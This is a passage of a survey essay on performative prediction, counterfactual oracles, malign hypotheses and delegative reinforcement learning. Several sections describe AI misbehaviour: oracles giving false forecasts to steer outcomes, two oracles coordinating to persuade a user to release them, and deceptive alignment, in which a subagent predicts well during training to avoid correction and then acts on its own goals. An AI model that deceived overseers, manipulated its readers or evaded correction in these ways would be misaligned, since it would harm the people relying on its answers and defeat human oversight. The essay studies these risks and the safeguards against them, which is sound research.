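Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the same condition for this basic method. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier deployments.

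Stable and optimal models are close together when there is enough curvature and sensitivity is low, but in general they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore develops methods that minimise performative risk directly. This suits a company that only wants low losses, but an oracle that minimised its performative risk would choose its forecasts partly for their effect on the world.

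### Scores that reward a false forecast

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The log score and the quadratic score are both proper, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated in 1956.

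When a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score may differ from the probability that results. If the newspaper prints 100 per cent, the probability of a run is 94.6 per cent and the expected quadratic score is 0.892, higher than for any other forecast. For every strictly proper scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world where exactly one forecast is self-consistent and another scores higher. They also show that this is typical of worlds drawn at random from a broad class in which the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. In these worlds, with probability 1, no self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some chance is optimal.

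The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the optimal forecast is wrong by at most L times its distance from one half, where L is the largest change in the true probability per unit of change in the forecast. The coin forecaster reaches this limit, with an error of 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

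For two outcomes, a designer who knows L can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the penalty for a given error must then be exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others, and a system trained on the rule might forecast poorly where the penalty is low. The rule also still favors either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

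*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a two-outcome model and constructs a class of rules that discourages manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If one predictor makes the outcome easier for both to predict, both scores rise and neither gains an advantage.

Another solution is to choose each forecast as if the outcome probabilities were fixed, and then update those probabilities after publication. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts. The forecast they reach may depend on where they start, but the forecaster has no incentive to steer towards any particular one.

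### Training that reveals a hidden incentive

Ordinary training seems to work this way, since each update reduces the error on data already collected. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners trained this way could still come to influence their own future data.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so predicting 0 for both is most accurate. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

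In another test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects loses 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to value only the current reward, so it should defect.

Standard algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often made the false prediction in the first test and cooperated in the second. The loss function and reward had not changed, but learners that had improved their own later situation tended to do better at selection, so their parameters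 spread.

Even without a population, Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only with a starting history that the researchers had chosen. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly sees each move followed by the same move. This makes cooperating look better than it is at any single step.

Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This brought the results of both tests close to those of standard algorithms, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and replacement at every step.

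Context swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and their interest in the article affected how likely they were to return. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, selecting learners for accuracy made predictions improve faster, but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so the results show only that selection can amplify them, not how strong they are in real services.

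### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, prevent the answer from affecting its own score. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. A user asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, a random event E erases the answer before anyone can read it.
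4. If E does not happen, the system gives the oracle a reward of 0 and shuts it down, and only then shows the answer to the user.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S(F, o).

The oracle's expected reward is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The probability P(E) is constant, and when E happens the answer cannot influence F because nobody reads it. The oracle therefore maximises its reward by reporting the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it receives no reward when anyone reads the answer. The scheme requires an automatic scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate.

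Each scored answer therefore meets the condition Hutter set for the passive forecaster. If the oracle is a Bayesian mixture that learns only from erased questions, its expected total error on all the scored answers is at most 6.9 nats, the earlier bound for a prior weight of 1/1000 on the truth. If the chance of a run on the bank without any forecast is 20 per cent, the oracle learns to answer 20 per cent and has no incentive to answer 10 or 90 instead.

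### The cost of rare feedback

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, one question in 100 yields a scored answer on average. To train the oracle on 1,000 scored answers, users have to ask roughly 100,000 questions and go without an answer to 1,000 of them. There is a 5 per cent chance that 300 questions in a row yield no score.

The mixture's guarantee also weakens by a factor of 100. Every answer has the same 1 per cent chance of erasure, so a limit of 6.9 nats on the scored answers becomes a limit of 690 nats on all answers, measured against what would happen if nobody read them.

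Users can ask several questions under one erasure event, which yields more scores per erasure but also loses more answers. They must also be able to find out the correct answer without seeing the oracle's. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns something useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that loses no answers because they are erased only in its planning model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a system for the probability of an event as if its output were immediately deleted, but warns that any probability could appear valid if this imagined situation contradicts the training data. Real erasures leave some questions unanswered, but they provide data about exactly the situation in the question.

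### A forecast of a world without the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecast. When people did read it, a company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 earned 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for this company is 10.5, which the scoring rule would penalise. The error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but the error on read ones did not. Even a perfectly trained oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on read forecasts.

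Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer knows its premise is false, and prefers an oracle that predicts what will happen after people read its answer. Several such forecasts may be self-consistent, and choosing between them is an act, so the oracle uses a fixed rule to report a set of probabilities instead. It reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it.

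If the oracle reports intervals and readers react smoothly enough, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. For the bank with a 20 per cent risk, the answer is "10 to 20 per cent", which leaves out the self-consistent forecast of 90 per cent. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for this bank it would give "10 to 90 per cent", which is of little use to depositors. Both versions require the oracle to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

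In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on a fixed dataset, so the consequences of its own answers never act as a reward during that training. The predictor can still estimate what publishing an answer would do. If several answers are self-consistent, separate software chooses between them using explicit, auditable criteria. Bengio and colleagues prove that this process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare at every level of training loss and that training does not favour them much. They allow later training runs to include the outcomes of earlier answers, so a series of runs could still resemble the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied.

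### Incentives that reach across questions

The counterfactual oracle's guarantee depends on the oracle maximising its reward for one question at a time. Suppose it instead maximises its total reward over many questions, and a false answer now would influence readers in a way that makes later questions easier. The system scores an answer only after an erasure, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so a false answer that would score c points less than an honest one has an expected loss of only 0.01c. If people read the false answer, which has a 99 per cent chance of happening, the scores of later answers would rise by g points in total. The expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01g, because those answers also count only 1 per cent of the time. The false answer is worthwhile if g is more than about 1.01c. Erasure reduces the loss and the gain by almost the same factor, so it barely discourages such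 an oracle from answering falsely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each question to be a separate episode, with no reward for anything that happens later. The population experiments suggest that this may not be enough if developers repeatedly keep the best-scoring versions of an oracle. Cohen and colleagues later combined single-episode rewards with physical isolation.

Using several oracles creates further problems. If the system erases one oracle's answer and the user then asks a second oracle the same question, people may act on the second answer. The first oracle may predict this, and then it no longer predicts a world without any answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. If the system erased each of two answers independently 1 per cent of the time, it would erase both only once in 10,000 questions, so erasing them together would provide useful feedback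 far more often.

Oracles could also coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a user who considers messages of up to 5 bits safe but needs a 10-bit answer to choose among 1,024 possibilities. The user asks two oracles for 5 bits each. If the user can't check one half before receiving the other, the oracles could each supply half of a message that persuades the user to release them both. The user can avoid this by scoring the first oracle and shutting it down before consulting the second, but only if the user can check each half separately. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave to future work whether it holds when several interact.

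## 2016–2025: Hypotheses that influence which data the learner sees

Erasing an oracle's answer keeps the answer from affecting its own score. A learner that acts lacks this protection, because the hypotheses in its mixture influence its actions. An imitator, for example, may sample each action from the mixture's prediction of what the mentor would do. If a hypothesis with posterior weight 0.1 assigns probability 1 to the mentor turning left, the imitator turns left with probability at least 0.1.

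If the truth is in the mixture, the expected ratio of a false hypothesis's weight to the truth's weight never rises, whatever policy the learner follows, and the chance that this ratio ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten. A false hypothesis that influences the learner's actions therefore mainly keeps weight it would otherwise lose, or causes damage before it loses any.

### Four ways around the evidence

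A hypothesis can lead the learner to situations where the hypothesis predicts well. Suppose an imitator is learning to drive and the mentor takes the wheel from time to time. One hypothesis matches the mentor exactly on motorways, but in towns it gives the mentor's actual actions half the probability that the truth does. Ten observed actions in town would divide its odds relative to the truth by 1,024, while actions on the motorway would leave them unchanged. If the hypothesis also predicts that the mentor would always choose the motorway, the imitator spends less time in towns and sees fewer of the mentor's actions that would lower those odds.

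A commenter on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) describes a case in which someone in the world deliberately produces a string of bits that one malign hypothesis predicts perfectly. If the other hypotheses treat each bit as a fair coin toss, 20 such bits multiply its weight relative to theirs by about a million. A mixture that contains the true hypothesis is partly protected, because that hypothesis also accounts for whoever produces the string.

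Some later imitators query the mentor when their leading hypotheses disagree. A malign hypothesis can also prevent the queries that would expose it, either by agreeing with the others or through an action that cuts off contact with the mentor. Demski also worries that a hypothesis that can force a query by disagreeing has some control over its timing. A self-driving car might then ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

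A prediction can also make itself true, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, and the hypothesis behind it then keeps its weight.

Finally, a hypothesis can cause one irreversible event that leaves the learner in a trap. The learner cannot escape by improving its beliefs, even if the hypothesis loses all its weight immediately afterwards.

### One deviation after 1,000 correct steps

Suppose a program watches an operator run a chemical plant and predicts each of the operator's actions. It has two hypotheses, the true one, with a prior weight of 0.4, and a malign one, with 0.6. For 1,000 steps they give identical predictions, so the weights don't change and the program makes no error. At step 1,001 an alarm sounds. The operator will certainly close a valve, but the malign hypothesis gives that action a probability of 0.01.

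If the program only predicts, it gives the correct action a probability of 0.406, which is an error of 0.90 nats, and the bound on its total error is 0.92 nats. When the operator closes the valve, the weight of the malign hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.015. A decision based on the bad prediction adds at most 1 unit of loss, and the program predicts almost perfectly from then on.

If the program replaces the operator just before the alarm and draws its action from the same prediction, the error is still 0.90 nats. But with probability 0.594 the program leaves the valve open, the tank bursts and the plant closes for good. If the plant would have produced 1 unit of value at each of 9,000 remaining steps, the expected loss is about 5,350 units. Because no operator is there to close the valve, the program never gets the observation that would have corrected its weights.

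A smaller prior weight on the malign hypothesis reduces the risk proportionally. With a weight of 0.01, the error is 0.01 nats and the expected loss is 89. A program that always took the most likely action would close the valve at this weight, but would certainly leave it open with the original weights.

### Low and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes situations where later correction is enough from those where it comes too late. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people.

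The formal version compares the system with an *aligned* one, which acts as its designers intend. Let ρ be the most that a single output can change expected utility if the system is aligned at every later step. Let k be the delay, in steps, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is for total utility over T decisions to fall short of the aligned system's by no more than a constant times

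ρk√T.

With ρ = 1, k = 10, a million decisions and a constant of 1, the shortfall is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. If a single decision can destroy a million units of value, ρ is a million and the bound rises to ten billion, which is too large to be useful.

Christiano adds up the effects of replacing one decision at a time, as in the proof for DAgger. If the training objective measures utility correctly and the loss function is convex, standard results for online learning give the bound. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects a similar result if ordinary training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

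High-stakes decisions fall under what Christiano calls "handling catastrophes", a problem he does not yet know how to formulate. The valve decision is high-stakes because retraining after the tank bursts would be useless. A system can also cause harm when the stakes are low. Christiano describes a world where safeguards slow every large change, yet conditions still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people cannot understand.

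### The argument that a good imitator is safe

All these routes require a malign hypothesis with enough weight to matter. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced system trained to imitate people is unlikely to contain a malign hypothesis that could cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter's central argument is that an advanced imitator of humans probably won't take control of humanity and allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite should carefully justify every step. They do not extend this reassurance to agents that plan over the long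 term to maximise reward, which they consider much more dangerous.

A critic can question what "well" means. The program at the chemical plant imitated perfectly for 1,000 steps, and its single deviation would have been easy to tell from human behaviour, but only after it happened. The central argument therefore depends on whether training is likely to produce an imitator that behaves well for a long time and then deviates at a critical moment. Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that training could do this, three of them especially influential.

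### Choosing what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that, contrary to a common suggestion, an oracle that only answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think". It must choose which information to acquire, how to process it and which of the many possible answers to give. Even telling someone that it is 7:30 depends on goal-directed actions, such as buying a watch and looking at it. A powerful system that pursued accurate answers might get them in unwelcome ways, and Yudkowsky imagines a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions. This is an extreme case of leading the learner to situations where it predicts well.

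Cohen and Hutter call this the Attention Director Argument and adapt it to imitators. To predict human actions accurately, an imitator may need a *subagent*, a goal-directed part of the program that decides where to direct attention. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the subagent would try to gain that control.

Their reply compares two models the subagent could have of its own actions. The first covers only their effects inside the current computation, such as which calculation runs next. The second also covers effects on the computer as a physical object and, through it, on the rest of the world. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable outside effect before it finishes. Later effects are of no use to the subagent, because its goal is to make the current prediction accurate.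 By Occam's razor, it should therefore adopt the first model, which is simpler and gives it no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that choosing actions requires a more complex model than a detailed description of Earth, even if, as a defender of the argument might say, the subagent needs that description anyway to predict people and it includes the computer. The description covers only the actions the subagent actually takes. To choose between actions, the subagent must also estimate the effects of actions it might take, so its model needs an extra rule that connects each possible action to the state of a particular computer.

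Cohen and Hutter's reply assumes that only the current computation matters, so it is weaker if training or selection rewards something beyond the current prediction. For example, if people publish a language model's text, later models may be trained on it. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues saw trained models influence their own later data, although the loss function did not reward them for it. Selection over many predictions could favour a subagent whose model includes such effects, and the reply's assumption would then fail.

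### Beings inside a hypothesis

In 2016, Christiano argued that the inhabitants of a simulated universe could manipulate predictions made with the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in a few of them. The inhabitants might realise that someone in another universe could be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then try to make their own universe's output match the data that person sees. The program simulating them would predict well and keep its weight until they inserted a well-timed false prediction. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after the demon that Descartes imagined might be deceiving him.

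Such a roundabout hypothesis could compete because the ordinary explanation is also long. A program that predicts a camera's output has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the camera is. The simulated beings would consider only places where a predictor guides important decisions. Suppose a universe has 2⁵⁰ possible places for the camera, of which 2³⁰ meet this condition. Picking out one of the smaller group takes 20 fewer bits. If describing the beings and their scheme takes fewer than 20 extra bits, their program has more prior weight than the ordinary one.

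Cohen and Hutter reply that a program can save the same 20 bits without any beings, by sampling directly from the places where predictors guide important decisions. The program with the beings has to do this too, and it must also describe who the beings are and why they carry out a resource-intensive scheme whose success they can never verify. If that longer explanation were the best one, Cohen and Hutter add, we should also believe that a demon has been feeding us our observations.

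It is hard to settle whether the beings make the program longer. A contributor quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that the program needs only simple laws and starting conditions from which a civilisation evolves and invents the scheme itself. A direct rule for finding "important decisions" might take more bits to write down than those laws and conditions, though nobody has calculated either length.

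The essay retracts its author's earlier objection to Christiano's argument, which was that the universal prior simply reasons correctly about evidence. According to the essay, the prior is flawed because it does not account for the fact that any predictor of our universe must be running somewhere inside it. It therefore assigns too low a probability to its data coming from a decision-maker's sensors, which gives an advantage to hypotheses about beings who target decision-makers. The author still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because life in the simulated universe would have to evolve fairly early, control enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes.

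In the comments on the essay, one participant argues that the bound on total prediction error rules out serious trouble. Another replies that a malign hypothesis can stay well within the bound and still make a false prediction at a critical moment. It can also make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to choose, and those predictions will go untested. The chemical plant calculation supports the second participant, since the fatal error there was within the bound.

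Cohen and Hutter's reply, if correct, makes the malign explanation less likely than its rivals but does not remove it from the mixture. If the malign explanation takes 20 more bits to describe than the true one, it starts with about a millionth of the true explanation's weight and keeps that ratio for as long as the two agree. An imitator that samples its actions from the mixture would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of following the malign explanation at the critical moment. Many such hypotheses with different critical moments would increase the total risk.

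### Behaving well only during training

Hubinger and co-authors described *deceptive alignment* in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator built from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network assigns higher probability to the mentor's recorded actions. Suppose this produces a network containing a subagent that has its own goals and knows it is in training. If the subagent predicts the mentor badly, training will change its parameters and perhaps its goals. It therefore avoids this correction by predicting well until deployment, when its outputs affect the world, and then acts on its own goals.

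Hubinger and co-authors claimed only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involve agents trained by reward, so they do not automatically apply to imitators. The first of their two further objections is that the subagent has no reason to acquire the necessary beliefs. Training selects it only for improving the current prediction, so it needs no concept of a world that continues after the next parameter update, or of itself still existing in that world.

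The second objection is that good behaviour would not protect the subagent. Some part of the network must work out what the mentor would do, and during training the subagent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time. A component that always outputs "yes" would do just as well, so training would tend to put the subagent's parameters to better use or let its other abilities decay. Cohen and Hutter compare it to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings, then gradually loses the second ability if training continues with pictures alone. The subagent cannot prevent such changes, because it must approve to keep predictions accurate, and approving does not stop the adjustments.

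Cohen and Hutter say that this second objection is not conclusive. It depends on the design of the network, and it becomes more complicated when the subagent and the imitating part share parameters. They also give no estimate of how quickly the subagent would decay. A critic can accept that training works against the subagent and still doubt that training would remove it before deployment.

### What a formal guarantee would have to exclude

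Demski thinks researchers put too much effort into blocking particular stories about how a malign hypothesis could arise, when the stories only illustrate a more general problem. A rich enough set of hypotheses contains some malign ones that score very well on the data. A powerful search keeps only hypotheses that score very well, so it may select a malign one. A guarantee would have to show that this is impossible or very improbable.

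To prove such a result, researchers first need a precise definition of what they want to exclude. The definition may cover harmless cases, but it must cover every dangerous one. Average accuracy on new data is a poor basis for it, because errors can be rare and still fall on critical decisions. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, ten of which are critical. A mistake that falls at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of affecting a critical decision, but the chance is 100 per cent if the mistake comes from a hypothesis that deviates only at critical decisions. Demski therefore suggests that a formal model could give errors more weight when they matter more.

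Demski knows of no way to prove that malign hypotheses are always more complex than honest ones, which would allow a preference for simplicity to exclude them. A hypothesis that predicts people must already describe goals and planning, so a malign version may be able to reuse these parts without adding complexity. It may be possible to turn any honest hypothesis into a malign one by inserting a short piece of code. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either. A traffic control system, for example, has to run for years, so a malign program could spread the calculation it needs for its deviation over that time.

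Cohen and Hutter's replies to Yudkowsky and Christiano rely on comparisons of this kind. They give reasons to think that the malign explanation is more complex, but they don't prove it. They think the burden of proof lies with those who predict disaster, because a successful imitation of a human is safe. Demski places it on anyone who claims that a system is safe. When stakes are low, Cohen and Hutter's reasons may be enough, since an occasional deviation does little harm and retraining can correct it. A high-stakes decision needs something closer to the proof Demski asks for, because a single deviation can do permanent harm.

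## 2019: Delegating risky actions to a mentor

A designer who cannot prove that every malign or mistaken hypothesis is improbable may still be able to keep such hypotheses from causing irreversible actions. Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* gives the agent one extra action, which lets a mentor choose the current move. The idea of a learner that asks for help goes back at least to Clouse's 1997 work. Kosoy's 2019 paper was, as far as its author knew, the first to prove a regret bound for such a learner. The bound does not require resets or a trap-free world.

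The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the current state and knows the reward for each state, which lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't know how its actions change the state. It starts with N hypotheses of equal weight. Each hypothesis pairs a model of how the world responds to actions with a model of the mentor, which gives the probability that the mentor takes each action in each state. When the agent queries the mentor, it sees both the mentor's action and the state that follows, so it learns about the world and the mentor together.

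Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step and multiplies regret by 1 − γ, so that the resulting *normalised regret* lies between 0 and 1.

### A safe mentor who may be mediocre

A mentor is *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- With probability above ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for an agent that plans far enough ahead.

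If ε = 0.1, the mentor can waste almost nine moves in ten, if none does permanent damage. On a slot machine with fewer than 1/ε levers, none of them a trap, a mentor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane. An agent that always queried this mentor would do no better than random play, and its normalised regret would not shrink however long it played. The agent must therefore outperform its mentor to achieve a low regret bound.

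### The algorithm

Kosoy's agent is a cautious form of Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis according to the posterior weights.
2. At each step, it picks an action that is optimal under that hypothesis and that the hypothesis expects the mentor to take with probability above ε.
3. If every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of taking this action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent makes a query.
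4. It updates the weights using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold η and rescales the other weights. If it discards the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the test in step 3, and makes a query when no action passes.

Without step 5, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could force a query whenever it gave the chosen action zero probability. Discarding such hypotheses lets the agent take small, calculated risks.

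### Why the agent avoids traps

A sane mentor never enters a trap, so the true hypothesis assigns probability zero to every action that leads into one. It blocks all these actions as long as it remains on the list, even if its weight is only slightly above η, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how dangerous an action is.

In the two-world example, where one of two actions leads to a permanent trap, one query is enough. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the other assigns probability zero to the action the agent prefers, so the agent asks the mentor. The mentor's move reveals which world the agent is in, and the agent has no regret.

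The box with two buttons takes longer. Button A gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 1 in the generous world and breaks the box in the barren one. Suppose each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2 and the threshold η is 0.05. The mentor presses B a fifth of the time in the generous world and never in the barren one. When the agent draws the generous hypothesis, it would press B, but the barren hypothesis rules this out, so the agent queries the mentor.

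If the mentor presses B, this refutes the barren hypothesis and the agent presses B from then on. It then earns 1 per step, compared with the mentor's average of 0.6. If the mentor presses A, the odds of the generous hypothesis fall by a fifth. After 14 such presses its weight is about 0.042, so the agent discards it and settles on A. This is the right choice in the barren world, and the agent has made it without ever pressing B. In the generous world, the mentor has a 4.4 per cent chance of pressing A 14 times in a row, and the agent would then lose half the available reward forever.

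In other problems, if the agent discards the true hypothesis, there may be nothing to stop it from entering a trap. Kosoy shows that the chance of ever discarding it, averaged over which hypothesis is true, is at most η(N − 1). This is because a hypothesis with a weight below η has a chance below η of being true, and the agent can discard hypotheses at most N − 1 times before only one is left.

The same test protects against the malign hypothesis at the chemical plant. An agent that sampled this hypothesis would otherwise leave the valve open, but the true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the operator closing it, so the agent queries the operator. The operator closes the valve, and the malign hypothesis loses almost all its weight before it causes any damage.

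### Why the queries run out

Each query is informative. The hypothesis the agent drew has a weight of at least η and assigns a probability above ε to the mentor taking the chosen action. At least one other hypothesis with a weight of at least η assigns that action a probability of zero, so the mentor's move helps to tell the two apart. If the agent has discarded the hypothesis it drew and no action passes the test, any action the mentor takes refutes at least one remaining hypothesis.

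For ε = 0.1, Kosoy's argument gives an expected information gain of at least 0.038η nats per query. The agent starts with ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of uncertainty about which of ten hypotheses is true. With η = 0.0086, the expected number of queries over its lifetime is therefore at most about 7,000. This calculation applies to an idealised version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent would otherwise discard it. The proof then limits how far the real agent can differ from the idealised one.

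### The size of the regret bound

Let m be the number of actions, and let t be how fast a state's value can change with γ, averaged over the hypotheses. Roughly, t measures how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose. The normalised regret, averaged over which hypothesis is true, is at most an unspecified constant times the sum of four terms. The last column gives each term's value for N = 10, ε = 0.1, m = 2, t = 1 and 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸, with η and T set as Kosoy recommends, to about 0.0086 and 23.

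| Term | Main source of loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | Discarding the true hypothesis | 0.086 |
| t/T | Recoverable damage carried over between intervals | 0.043 |
| √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) | Following false hypotheses while learning from rewards | 0.008 |
| (1 − γ)T ln N · (1/ε + m) / η² | Making queries | 0.085 |

A lower threshold better protects the true hypothesis but leads to more queries. Longer intervals reduce the cost of switching but make the agent follow each false hypothesis for longer. With the recommended values, if γ is close enough to 1, the normalised regret under any single hypothesis is at most

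C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + m) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is another unspecified constant. The number of queries grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on normalised regret falls by a factor of ten, while the number of queries rises by a factor of ten.

In the worked example, the agent plans about 100 million steps ahead, or about three years at one decision per second, and the bound on its normalised regret is about 0.86C. Normalised regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative if C is above 1.16. Reducing the bound to 0.086C would require planning a trillion steps ahead, or about 32,000 years. The number of hypotheses also matters far more than in passive prediction. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100 raises the bound from 0.86C to about 32C, while the bound on a passive forecaster's total error only doubles,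 from 2.3 to 4.6 nats.

The probability of making more than K queries is at most C(0.86 + 38,000/K). The 38,000/K term falls to 0.1 when K is about 380,000, or 0.4 per cent of the planning horizon, but the 0.86 term doesn't shrink as K grows. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle and that queries eventually become rare, but it gives almost no numerical assurance for an agent like the one in this example.

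### What the designer must already have

The mentor must be safe in every state the agent could reach, and the test in step 3 checks only whether a probability is zero. Suppose the operator at the chemical plant leaves the valve open by mistake once in a billion alarms. The true hypothesis then gives this action a positive probability and no longer blocks it. An agent that has drawn the malign hypothesis would leave the valve open without asking, so a mistake the mentor makes once in a billion alarms could become likely for the agent.

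The list of hypotheses must also include the true one, with a correct model of the mentor. In every hypothesis, the mentor must be sane for that hypothesis's world, so the list can't include a world with a trap the mentor doesn't know about and might walk into. This assumption lets the agent learn from the mentor, whose behaviour is evidence about where the traps are only if the mentor knows where they are.

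The agent isn't *anytime*, meaning its settings depend on a discount rate fixed in advance. A designer who later wants it to plan further ahead has to choose new values of η and T. The rates also require a finite list. Kosoy's 2017 essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which contains an earlier version of the theorem, shows that the agent can still learn with an infinite list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but gives no rate. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) takes a different approach to asking for help that can also handle continuous spaces.

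### Corrupted states and emergencies

Kosoy's 2017 essays also cover problems that the 2019 paper leaves out. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor sees the reward, and the agent must infer it from the mentor's choices. This requires a better mentor, one whose most likely action is the optimal one. The later essay drops that condition by letting the agent see the reward directly.

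Both essays allow for *corrupted states*, in which the mentor and the reward signal are unreliable. An agent might reach one by tampering with its reward sensor or manipulating the mentor. The mentor needs to be sane only in uncorrupted states, but must never move from an uncorrupted state to a corrupted one. The agent's test then blocks such moves just as it blocks traps. This relaxes the assumption that the agent can always trust its feedback, but Kosoy concedes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the requirements are still unrealistic for humans. These requirements also rule out using the agent to prevent a disaster that people can't prevent themselves.

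To see why, suppose a disaster has a small chance of happening at every step until someone averts it. Any delay then loses long-term value, so a sane mentor would have to avert the disaster in the best possible way, and the agent would add little. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* (2017) therefore separates dangerous states, where a disaster is still possible, from safe ones, where someone has averted it. In dangerous states, the mentor's delays and mistakes may lose a small amount of long-term value at each step.

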